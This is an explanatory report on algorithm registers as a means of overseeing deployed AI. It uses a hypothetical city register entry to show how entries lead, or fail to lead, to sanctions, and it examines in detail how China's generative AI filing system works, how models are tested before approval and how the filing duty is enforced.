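# What algorithm registers have revealed about overseeing deployed AI systems

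## What an algorithm register is and how it could support oversight

An algorithm register, or registry, is an official list of algorithms or AI systems in use, with a description of each. "Algorithm" here means a procedure, nearly always software, that turns data into a result such as a score, ranking, decision or paragraph of text. A city might list the chatbot on its website and the program that picks restaurants for inspection. An internet company might have to tell a regulator how its app ranks posts. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms created the first large mandatory system. Several governments in Europe and North America now keep their own registers.

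The case for algorithm registers starts from the fact that regulators, courts and citizens cannot question a system they don't know exists. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, gave this argument political force in the Netherlands. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on a Dutch government website, presents the national register as a crucial tool for winning back public trust. The Dutch government's *About the Algorithm Register* page also lists trust as an aim, along with a stronger position for citizens and more accountability for government. But a register can increase trust without increasing accountability, since a reassuring entry may raise trust even if nobody has checked the system it describes.

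Researchers disagree about whether a register has to be public. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) includes public access in its definition. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes databases open mainly to regulators. The broader definition is better for questions of oversight, because a regulator with a full file may be able to do more than members of the public with a summary.

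### A sample entry

*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), a study for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), records which information appears most often in registers of government systems. The entry below uses the ten most common fields. The city of Norhaven and its software are invented.

| Field | Norhaven's entry | Why a reader might want it |
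|---|---|---|
| Name | Housing Benefit Review Selector | To ask about the right system |
| Purpose and output | Scores each claim from 0 to 100 for likely overpayment; each month caseworkers review the 200 highest | To see how the score affects a claimant |
| Responsible unit | Benefits Office, City of Norhaven | To know who answers for it |
| Technique | Logistic regression (a simple statistical formula) fitted to past reviews | To judge what errors are likely |
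| Status | In use since March 2025 | To tell live systems from plans and pilots |
| Data sources | Claim forms, population register, results of past reviews | To spot biased or unlawful data |
| Developer | Outside supplier | To know whether the city built it |
| Contact | Telephone number and email of the Benefits Office | To ask or complain |
| Personal data | Yes | To see whether data protection law applies |
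| Source code | Not public | To know whether outsiders can test it |

A claimant who found this entry would know that a scoring system exists and whom to call, but not how often the score is wrong, what law permits it, or how to appeal. Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers* summarises French guidance from 2021 that proposed four groups of information: the responsible agency, the context in which officials use the algorithm, the impact of the decision, and the technical workings. Norhaven's ten fields include almost nothing about impact.

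Few registers have the fields that a claimant or her lawyer would want most. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) sorted the contents of national and international registers into 23 comparable fields. Every register had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, but only one had a field for appeals. Fields for risks, legal basis and outside evaluation each appeared in only two. The count for risks may be too low because it excludes the UK register, which includes a breakdown of potential risks according to *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

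### Filings, public lists and internal inventories

Some registers consist of filings in which companies describe their own products to a regulator, which may demand changes before a product reaches the market. China's is the main example. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, worked out from the system's user manual that companies submit much more than the authorities publish. Because oversight is mainly the regulator's job, a public entry with little detail does not necessarily mean that officials know little.

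In public lists of government systems, like Norhaven's, public bodies describe to outside readers the software they use. Usually nobody has to approve an entry, and the body that writes it is also the one under scrutiny. Oversight therefore depends on outside readers, or on a regulator who chooses to use the list.

Governments also keep inventories for internal management. A central ministry may want to know which agencies have bought the same tool twice, which pilots never ended, or where a risky use needs attention. According to the OECD, three of the 36 countries in its survey (Australia, Canada and Estonia) require agencies to report their AI uses to a central repository, and ten more have a repository but make reporting voluntary. An internal inventory can support oversight without being published if the ministry has authority over the agencies and exercises that authority. It can also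 become a public list later. Every country in the survey with an open register also has a central repository.

In practice, registers mix these purposes. US federal agencies publish inventories that they also use for management. The planned EU database will take entries from both companies and public bodies, and its section for areas such as policing and migration will be closed to the public.

### Models, products and uses

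Comparing two registers by size requires knowing whether an entry in each one stands for a model, a product or a use. A model is the trained core of a system, such as a language model that produces text. A product is what somebody builds on a model and sells or offers, such as a translation app. A use is what a particular organisation does with the product, such as translating letters from asylum seekers.

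If a government puts three products built on one model to twelve uses, a register of models gains one entry, a register of products three, and a register of uses twelve, all for the same software. The risks also arise at different levels. Unlawful training data is a fault of the model and affects everything built on it, whereas a translation tool that does little harm in a tourist office may do a lot in an asylum hearing. China's filing system has separate tracks for services and large models. Pi and colleagues attribute this to the difference in risks, since service filings cover effects on users and model filings cover training data and technical capability.

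Das and Guha assembled 8,368 records on AI in 72 countries, some describing systems and others describing use cases or applications. They rightly don't treat the totals as a measure of how much AI each government uses, because even two lists of the same country's systems can differ widely. Norway's national list had 179 records, and a European collection had 65 for Norway. Das and Guha could match 48 records between the two lists, out of 196 distinct records, an overlap of about 24%. That was the highest overlap among the eight pairs of sources they compared. Some of the mismatch may come from different definitions or from matches they could not confirm, but neither list can be treated as complete.

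### How common registers are

Counts of the registers themselves need the same caution. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena listed 83 repositories of government algorithms worldwide in November 2024, of which 75 were active. National bodies ran 49 of the 83 and regional or local bodies ran 17. Universities, civil society groups, private organisations and supranational bodies ran the rest. Some sources give a figure of 69, which comes from an earlier stage of the same project that GPAI's *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* dates to spring 2024.

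Of the 75 active repositories, 37 were in the United States and 14 in the Netherlands. The American number is high partly because the study counted each federal agency's inventory separately. The study excluded registers of private companies' algorithms, including China's filing system.

The OECD found open registers in only six of the 36 countries in its 2023 and 2024 data, which did not include the United States or Germany. Another 2025 count, which Peljto and colleagues cite, found 34 registers within the EU alone, but it counted a city's register the same as a national one.

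### From an entry to a sanction

Suppose that Norhaven's software does something the sample entry leaves out. When a score passes 90, the program stops the claimant's payments at once, before any caseworker has looked at the file. Suppose too that national law forbids stopping a benefit without human review. For the register to end this practice through official action, five things have to hold:

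1. The city lists the system.
2. The entry is accurate and specific enough to reveal the automatic stop.
3. Someone with power over the city reads it.
4. The practice breaks a rule.
5. A sanction exists, such as a fine or an order to stop, and the reader can use it.

If all five conditions hold, an inspector opens the entry, sees the threshold of 90 and orders the city to remove it, but the failure of any one condition prevents this.

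Norhaven's Benefits Office might leave its system off the register because it regards the formula as ordinary statistics rather than AI. It would have some support, since Peljto and colleagues note that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines cite logistic regression as an example of something that is not an AI system. That classification makes no difference to a claimant who loses her rent money. A register's coverage is the share of systems that belong in it that are actually listed. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody has counted the missing systems.

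Alternatively, the city could list the selector and publish the entry in the table. Every statement in that entry is true, but an inspector reading it would not learn about the automatic stops. Das and Guha distinguish two causes of such omissions. The form may have no field for the information, or the field may be left blank. Counting each field in each register once, they found that 61.5% had a value in every eligible record, while 12.8% were blank in more than half. These figures measure only completeness, and a complete entry can still be vague or false. Peljto and colleagues point out that the body writing the entry typically uses the system itself and has no duty to have the entry independently verified.

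An accurate entry supports oversight only if someone who reads it can act on it. A graduate student who notices the threshold can write to the city, but the city can ignore her. An inspector can do more, but only if checking entries is part of somebody's job. A Dutch ministry official told Digital Government that the register gives regulators "a starting point" for assessing whether a process is careful. That is a fair description, but it doesn't tell us whether regulators use the register this way. The institutions that could do so are often weak. In the OECD survey, 30 of 36 countries had a body to oversee or advise on AI in government, but most of these bodies wrote guidance, and only 11 countries audited systems after deployment.

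If there were no law against stopping benefits without review, the inspector could read a frank and complete entry, think the practice cruel, and have no ground to intervene. A duty to describe a system does not by itself make any use of it unlawful. A use is unlawful only if it breaks some other law, such as one on data protection, discrimination or administrative procedure, and an entry without a field for legal basis gives the inspector little help in finding that law.

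In the last and simplest failure, the inspector establishes a breach, but under the statute she can only send a recommendation, which Norhaven files and ignores.

These losses compound. If each of the four steps other than the breach itself succeeds in 80% of the cases that reach it, about 41% of unlawful systems lead to a sanction (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50% per step, about 6% do. The percentages are invented, but the arithmetic explains why a register with good coverage may still produce very little action.

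Some effects occur outside the sequence. An official who has to write "payments stop automatically above 90" may realise that she cannot defend the rule and have it removed before anyone else reads the entry. Pi and colleagues stress that preparing and reviewing records can itself change how an organisation behaves. Such changes do not result in fines or orders, so a register may have had an effect even if no sanctions followed. Anyone who claims such a hidden benefit needs evidence from inside the organisation.

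### What counts as enforcement

People who say that a register "is enforced" may mean quite different things, and a register needs a separate verdict on each.

Enforcing the duty to register means acting against someone for a missing, late or false entry. A regulator that fines Norhaven for leaving the selector off the list is enforcing this duty. Once the city files a correct entry, the matter is closed, and payments may continue to stop as before. Even mandatory systems differ in how they enforce registration. Pi and colleagues describe Chinese rules that can keep an unfiled service off the market, and a British requirement that carries no formal penalty for a department that publishes no record.

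Substantive enforcement means acting against a harmful or unlawful system because of what its register entry showed. The order to remove the threshold of 90 would qualify. It would not qualify if the inspector first heard of the stopped payments from an angry claimant and looked up the entry afterwards, because the complaint would have led to the order and the register would at most have saved her some time.

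In indirect accountability, auditors, courts, legislators, journalists and citizens use register entries to press for change. For example, a Norhaven councillor might read the entry, ask in public how many of the 200 monthly reviews find an overpayment, learn that nine do, and get the council to cancel the contract. She can do this even if no law was broken and she has no power to fine, as long as the entry is good enough to prompt the question and the council is willing to listen.

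## China: what companies file and what the regulator and the public learn

Chinese companies file descriptions of their algorithms and AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Such a filing is called *bei'an* in Chinese. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes a long tradition of these filings, covering everything from construction projects to the colour of a car. Most of the older systems only keep a record and are not licences. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of AI filings, partly because the CAC now runs several procedures under similar names.

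### Three sets of rules

The first rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover "algorithmic recommendation", which they define broadly. The term includes software that generates content, personalises a feed, ranks items, filters search results or dispatches work, such as orders for delivery riders (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022).

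Under Article 24, a provider has ten working days after starting a service to file, so the service can be running before the regulator knows about it. The filing includes the provider's name, the type of algorithm, its field of application, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes to publish. If the provider changes any of the filed information, it has ten working days to update the filing.

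If the materials are complete, Article 25 requires the CAC or one of its local branches to grant the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. The article lists no other ground for refusal. Other articles give officials some control over the algorithms themselves, by requiring a security assessment and letting officials inspect an algorithm and set a deadline for corrections.

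A second set of rules, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. The term largely overlaps with generative AI. Article 19 requires filings both from companies that offer such a service and from "technical supporters", which supply the technology behind it. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) conclude that the duty to file reaches both the makers of applications and the makers of the underlying models. The same model can therefore be filed twice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of the search company Baidu. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and once as a technical supporter, for its business products.

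The third set, the interim measures on generative AI, followed in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 rules, so its wording adds almost nothing to them. But the CAC also built a second, much more demanding procedure for generative models. A company with a public chatbot typically goes through the old procedure and then the new one.

### Which services have to file

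All three sets of rules limit the duty to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase comes from earlier CAC provisions on security assessments, which *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a law firm's guide to algorithm filing by Wang and Yang, quotes in full. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming and similar services, and even services that only add such a function. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity.

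An online shop with a discussion forum would meet the first part. The second part has no obvious limit, and Wang and Yang advise companies to assume that any service providing information to the public may qualify. The first 30 algorithms that the CAC published, in August 2022, support this advice because, according to Sheehan, they ranged from search-engine filters to apps that recommend parenting tips.

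Some officials appear to ignore the limit. The main text of the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide to the procedures, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, says that anyone in China who uses recommendation algorithms to serve users online must file. For generative AI, industry insiders told Bit Wise that the authorities may even include some products intended only for business customers.

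This vagueness probably improves coverage, because a cautious company will file when in doubt rather than risk a fine. But it also makes coverage impossible to calculate, since the rules don't make clear which systems must be registered.

### What Weibo's entry leaves out

Weibo is a Chinese social network whose "hot search" feature ranks trending topics. Its public entry, as Sheehan and Du report it, amounts to a formula:

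hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

They say that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this. The formula also has no term for manual intervention, although Article 11 of the 2022 rules requires providers to have a mechanism for it and to promote "mainstream" values in hot-search lists. The entry therefore wouldn't explain why a topic had vanished from the list.

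The table compares such an entry with the regulator's fuller file. Sheehan and Du and the Pekingnology newsletter article *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* reconstructed that file from the filing system's user manual.

| Subject | What the company submits | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| How the algorithm works | A short description, plus a section on "algorithm strategy" | A general description, such as Weibo's formula |
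| Training data | Names and descriptions of open-source and in-house datasets | Nothing |
| Biometric or identity data | Whether the inputs include any | Nothing |
| Security | A self-assessment report of up to 20 megabytes | Nothing |

Sheehan and Du treat the list of datasets as a requirement, but Pekingnology says the section on the source of training data is optional. If it is optional, the CAC may know no more than the public about the data behind some algorithms. The manual does not show what companies must write about strategy or risks and their prevention, and Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over source code.

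Some public entries are more informative than Weibo's. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, lists the behaviour that feeds its recommendations, including clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. It also describes how it mixes in random videos and subjects the user seldom watches. The food delivery company Meituan wrote in its entry that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and gives riders the longest. The entry followed a public outcry in 2020 over the danger tight deadlines posed to riders. A rider or journalist can at least dispute such a specific claim, although Sheehan could not establish whether working conditions had improved.

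Officials could also struggle to understand the information they received. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report on a meeting at which staff of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language because CAC officials knew so little about the technology. Sheehan and Du still thought the early filings could alert the regulator to what it did not know and give it a basis for demanding more. For generative AI, the CAC soon went beyond written descriptions and began testing the products.

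### How a generative model gets through

Suppose that a company in Guangzhou has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. The Guangzhou bureau's guide sets out six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial branch of the CAC and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents. These include a security assessment, the service agreement, the privacy policy, rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions.
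3. It tests the model itself and creates accounts through which officials can use it.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial branch.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model according to their feedback, and submits it again.
6. The national CAC repeats the review and the technical assessment. A model that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails has to go through the filing again.

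The company must supply two kinds of test account, one with its added content filters on and one with them off. An official can therefore see whether the model itself avoids a forbidden answer or a separate filter blocks it.

Lawyers who had guided companies through the process told Bit Wise that it could involve several rounds of fine-tuning (further training to change the model's behaviour) before the CAC was satisfied. Some said the CAC had hired outside agencies to run the tests. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial branches tested models or only forwarded the paperwork. Practice may vary by province, though in Guangzhou both levels test models. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of the filing data, puts the usual time from filing to approval at two to five months.

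The authorities do not publish their tests, but a national technical standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 gives companies numbers to aim for. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, includes these figures:

| What the company prepares | Minimum size | Result expected in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, with weekly updates | None given |
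| Questions that might produce unacceptable content | 2,000, with monthly updates | At least 90% acceptable answers in samples of 1,000 or more |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused in a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused in a sample of 300 or more |

A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 questions and still pass. The standard applies the 90% threshold to the model's output before any further processing, which would explain why officials want accounts without filters.

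The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing by having its chatbot refuse every question about politics. The standard requires test questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs" that the model should not refuse.

An answer counts as unacceptable if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks but only 20 for each of the rest, so 850 of the minimum 1,130 questions, about three quarters, concern political values and discrimination. The standard has no separate category for help with hacking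 or building weapons, though an item on other illegal content might cover some of it.

It is hard to know how strictly officials apply these numbers. The 90% threshold is in the body of the standard, but the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and the AI company DeepSeek helped draft the standard. In its introduction, CSET questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Bit Wise's sources all expected the official tests to centre on content, and the standard gives good reason to agree with them.

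### Notice or licence?

In early 2024, two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy described the system in opposite ways. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) accepted that the 2023 measures had introduced a licensing requirement but argued that it had since become less strict. She based this on interviews in December 2023 with lawyers and legal scholars, who had observed that many AI firms now only had to submit their security assessments to local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. She took this as a sign that the government was putting growth ahead of strict regulation.

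Sheehan wrote that regulators had in practice begun to treat filing "more like a licensing regime" by not accepting a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe and secure.

The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 described two procedures, which helps to explain the disagreement between Zhang and Sheehan. The original algorithm filing was relatively easy and largely a formality, which fits Zhang's account. The generative AI filing involved repeated testing and could keep a product off the market, as Sheehan had written. Sheehan's reading is therefore right for a company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public.

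Zhang's reading also partly applies to a lighter route called registration (*dengji*), which is for applications that call a model that has already passed the full filing, such as a travel app that sends its users' questions to DeepSeek. Local CAC offices handle registrations. Under the Guangzhou bureau's guide, applicants don't have to submit a security assessment, but they are still expected to supply test accounts, so registering involves more than notifying the regulator.

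The written law lags behind this practice. If officials must grant a filing whenever the materials are complete, they have no obvious basis for sending a model back for more fine-tuning. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. In the Chinese law article *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, Liu (2025) reports that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed, and criticises its unclear scope and weak disclosure arrangements. Another Chinese article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, proposes defining the authorities' duties as receiving materials and reviewing procedure. Taken literally, that would bring the generative AI filing much closer to a notice.

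The CAC has eased the burden since these interviews, mostly by letting more products register instead of completing the full filing. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline the filing of large models and cut companies' compliance costs. In September and October 2026, 224 applications completed registration and 133 services completed the full filing. Zhang was right about how the requirements were changing for products built on other companies' models, but each of those products still depends on a model that the CAC has tested.

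### Why the totals differ

The two-month figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November 2026. By 31 October, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so registrations more than doubled in ten months.

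The new filings included three services that run on mobile phones and one for "human-like" interaction. Human-like interaction services now have their own rules, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026. A University of Cologne blog links the rules to official concern about people becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions.

*Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the public records by the research firm Trivium China, counted 3,739 generative tools in April 2025, three times the number of filed services in the CAC's latest notice. The count is higher because 3,234 of Trivium's records came from the deep synthesis list, which the CAC publishes separately and does not include in its generative AI totals. That list is long because it includes simple tools as well as large models. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm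 Filing List* records that the CAC added 487 algorithms to it in a single batch in August 2024. At that time only 190 models had completed the generative AI filing.

The other 505 records in Trivium China's count came from the generative AI list. Only these are comparable with the new figures, either the 1,245 filed services or, if Trivium also counted registered applications, the combined total of 2,200.

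These totals don't measure the number of distinct products or models. The same chatbot can be on both lists, and a company may file once as a provider and again as a technical supporter. Many registered applications may use the same few models. Trivium China also suspected that its data contained some duplicates.

### What outsiders found in the records

Despite their gaps, the lists have become a useful source on China's AI industry. Trivium China found 2,353 company names in the records and estimated that, after allowing for subsidiaries, about 2,000 companies were offering generative tools to the public. Only around 650 of them had filed tools for other businesses to build on, which Trivium took as a rough sign of more advanced work. The number of filings mostly reflects how many apps and subsidiaries a company has. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records, while DeepSeek, whose model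 had surprised many people around the world a few months earlier, had three.

Nearly 80% of the records came from Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu. More than half were for general-purpose AI or for making images, sound and video. Education (222 records) and health (203) were the largest specific sectors. Trivium had DeepSeek's model sort the records by sector and checked a sample of 500, so the sector counts are approximate. About 22% of the tools belonged to organisations with some tie to the state, including private companies in which a state fund held shares. Foreign multinationals accounted for 0.5%, including a shopping assistant filed by IKEA.

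Qian extended the work to more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and reached similar conclusions about geography and the dominance of private companies. She also found that dozens of cities in the leading provinces pay companies a reward for each filing, usually between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000). Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. A cluster of filings may therefore reflect local rewards as much as local innovation. The rewards also improve the register's coverage, because they give companies that might not have filed a financial reason to do so.

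Almost all of these findings are about the industry rather than its products' effects on people. The public generative AI records contain names, places, dates and at most a very brief description of the product. An analyst can use them to map a market, but a user who suspects that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice will find little in them to support a complaint.

### What the lists leave out

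The CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45% had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed. Sixty of the 305, for example, came from academic institutions, which may never have planned a public launch. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. Some companies may keep trying for a long time. Without the number of attempts or any test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC sends back most models or hardly any.

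New versions of a model are also missing. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are very different models, but Qian found that both come under a single DeepSeek entry. The 2022 rules require companies to report changes to their filings, yet the Cyberspace Administration of China's November 2026 notice reported only one changed filing in two months, from a list of more than 1,100 services. Companies' announcements suggest that they release new versions more often than that, so most updates probably do not count as changes to a filing.

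The regulator may know more than the list shows, because Bit Wise heard that its officials stay in contact with companies after launch. But the technical standard has companies do their own safety assessment after an important update. People may therefore be using a model that no official tested before its release.

The system deliberately excludes whole areas of use. The generative AI measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a bank does not have to list its internal tool for assessing loans. Military systems do not have to be listed either, nor do services that Chinese companies offer only abroad.

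The same limit excludes most government uses of AI. A chatbot in the Ningxia region that answers the public's questions about social security is on the list, because the public uses it. A program like Norhaven's, which scores benefit claims inside a government office, would not be. While drafting the 2022 rules, the CAC consulted an expert who pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms used by its own agencies. Sheehan notes that the public entries in the two systems are closely similar, although China's describe companies' products.

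## China: enforcement of the duty to file

When a Chinese company launches a news feed or a chatbot without the required filing, the local internet regulator often summons the company and sets a deadline for it to comply. The regulator can also impose a fine, but the fines are small. Removal from app stores can cost the company far more, and national campaigns since 2025 have made removal more likely.

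### Penalties for missing and false filings

Under Article 31 of the 2022 rules, in the translation by Toner and colleagues, officials first warn or publicly criticize a company that fails to file, update its filing or display its filing number, and order it to correct the fault within a set time. If the company refuses, or if the circumstances are "grave", they suspend its "information updates" and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,430 to $14,300). The rules do not define "grave".

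Under Article 33, if a company obtains a filing by hiding facts or submitting false materials, the CAC or its provincial branch cancels the filing and issues a warning or a criticism. In serious cases, it also suspends updates and imposes a fine in the same range, so a company that lies in its filing faces the same maximum fine as one that never files.

Even the maximum is only a fifth of the usual minimum reward that Qian found cities paying for a completed filing.

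Article 31 defers to other laws that set their own penalties, so an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law could raise the penalty for failing to file. The amendments in force since 1 January 2026 increased fines but, as Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* notes, left operators' obligations unchanged. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains that ordinary network operators who neglect their cybersecurity duties now face fines of up to 2 million yuan, instead of 100,000, if the consequences are grave, as in a large data leak. Fines for failing to remove illegal content also went up, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026). The new article on AI mostly provides for state support for research, data and computing power.

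None of these changes concerns filing, so the maximum fine for failing to file still appears to be 100,000 yuan. If an unfiled chatbot leaks its users' data, its owner might pay a fine twenty times as large for the leak.

### The filing number as a condition of access

Under Article 26, a company must show its filing number clearly on its website or app and link to the published entry. The Cyberspace Administration of China similarly requires generative AI apps to name the model they use and give the filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Few users will look the number up, but an app store can check it against the public list in a minute and reject a product that has none.

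App stores were removing AI products before the generative AI measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, according to Han Kun Law Offices, a leading store announced that it was taking down nearly 100 apps that offered services related to ChatGPT. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. It mentioned the deep synthesis rules and a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but not filing numbers.

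By July 2026, Huawei had added a special review of generative AI filings and content labels to its app store, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), an official account of that year's campaign. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the app stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their vetting of developers and were rechecking apps they already carried. It did not specify whether all four ask for a filing number.

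Without app store checks, the CAC would need many inspectors to find every unfiled app. Stores already review each app and can refuse any that are unfiled. A developer that could easily pay a 10,000 yuan fine may not be able to do without Huawei's customers.

However, a store cannot keep an unfiled service off the open web. Its reviewers may also accept an unregistered app that displays the genuine filing number of a model it calls.

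Some companies believe that a model's filing number also covers the products they build on it. Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law firm's article on enforcement, describe one such company, which had built a filed model's question-and-answer function into its product. During a local inspection, the regulator told the company that the product needed its own filing or registration.

The boundary between the two procedures is also unclear. Zhu and Lü advise that writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents will not normally require a new filing, but that substantial further training may. No public rule specifies how much training would require one. A careful company can therefore choose the wrong procedure, and a store that sees a valid registration number cannot easily detect the mistake.

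An app that depends on Huawei's store needs a filing number to reach its users. This fits badly with Liu's article on the filing duty, which argues that filing should count as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that records information without itself granting or removing rights. If he is right, a missing number should be only a fault in a company's paperwork.

### What happened to individual companies

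In an early enforcement case, the regulator in Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, acted against a small business called the Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio. The studio ran more than ten websites and offered ChatGPT without a security assessment. In mid-2024 officials summoned its representatives and ordered them to disable access at once, according to Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*. The article mentions neither a fine for the studio nor an invitation to file. The duty to file amounts to a ban for a reseller like this, because OpenAI does not allow the use of its technology in mainland China and the studio could hardly have brought ChatGPT through months of official testing.

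Tech Edition lists three more offenders: an AI writing platform, a gaming site and a provider of legal services. They had failed to censor illegal content from generative AI services that they had not disclosed. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) also counts four penalised providers, but with three punished for illegally offering generative AI services and one for spreading illegal content. These may well be the same four businesses, in which case the outlets disagree on which offence was more common. Neither gives the penalty for each business. Tech Edition mentions only "administrative punishment", which it says includes fines, closure and detention.

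In 2025 the Shanghai regulator penalised three services that had not met the filing or registration requirements, according to the technology news site TechNode, which did not specify the penalties. Li describes what may be some of the same cases in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Several generative AI platforms in the city had skipped the security assessment, produced pornographic and violent content and material involving money laundering, and violated personal data rights. The authorities ordered some of the companies to make extensive corrections and suspended their services pending a review.

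Li, a lawyer at Reed Smith, blames the harmful content on the missing assessments. An assessment might have caught it. But the regulator had already seen the content, so we can't tell from the suspensions what happens to a company whose only fault is not doing the assessment.

MLex's *China regulator summons Sanya company over algorithm security lapses* (2026) summarises an official statement from March 2026 about an unnamed company in Sanya, a city on the island of Hainan. The company had begun offering a recommendation service without first filing or doing a security assessment. The city regulator summoned it, demanded immediate corrections and set a deadline for completing the filing. The summary mentions neither a fine nor a suspension. The regulator warned that such lapses could lead to harmful information, but does not seem to have found any.

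The wording of the Sanya complaint is odd, because Article 24 gives a company ten working days after launch to file. Perhaps the company had missed that deadline. Local officials may also expect companies to file before launch, as they do with generative AI, even though the article allows them to file afterwards.

Two further cases are among the ten "typical cases" that the CAC published in September 2026. A company in Jiangsu province ran two websites that relayed users' questions to several large models, without having done a security assessment. The local regulator issued a warning and ordered the company to correct the fault and deal strictly with the staff responsible. A company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside the messaging service WeChat. The company had not labelled its AI content or met the assessment requirement,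 and the regulator ordered it to take the program offline.

The other eight cases on the list involved problems such as hacked websites, leaked files and the unlawful collection of personal data. Regulators imposed fines in six of those eight cases and in neither of the AI cases. The regulator picked these ten examples, so they are not a fair sample, but they suggest that officials respond to a missing assessment by having the problem fixed or the service shut down, and reserve fines mainly for security and privacy failures.

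In the Jiangsu and Sichuan cases, the CAC cited missing assessments rather than missing filings. The two duties are closely linked but have separate legal bases. Counting only the cases that mention filing would miss some of the enforcement that keeps unfiled services off the market.

Prohibited content can also lead to penalties when filing is not at issue. In December 2025, a regulator in another part of Chongqing penalised the operator of an AI platform whose chat function had generated such content. The summary in MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) attributes this to missing security and moderation systems.

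### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Most of the large numbers in reports on Chinese AI enforcement come from campaigns, in which the CAC sets targets for several months and its local branches pursue them. The first big campaign against AI misuse began in April 2025. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* gives the national results to June and describes the targets as face-swapping, voice cloning and unlabelled AI content. In Shanghai, the regulator focused on six types of violation, including unregistered AI services, according to TechNode.

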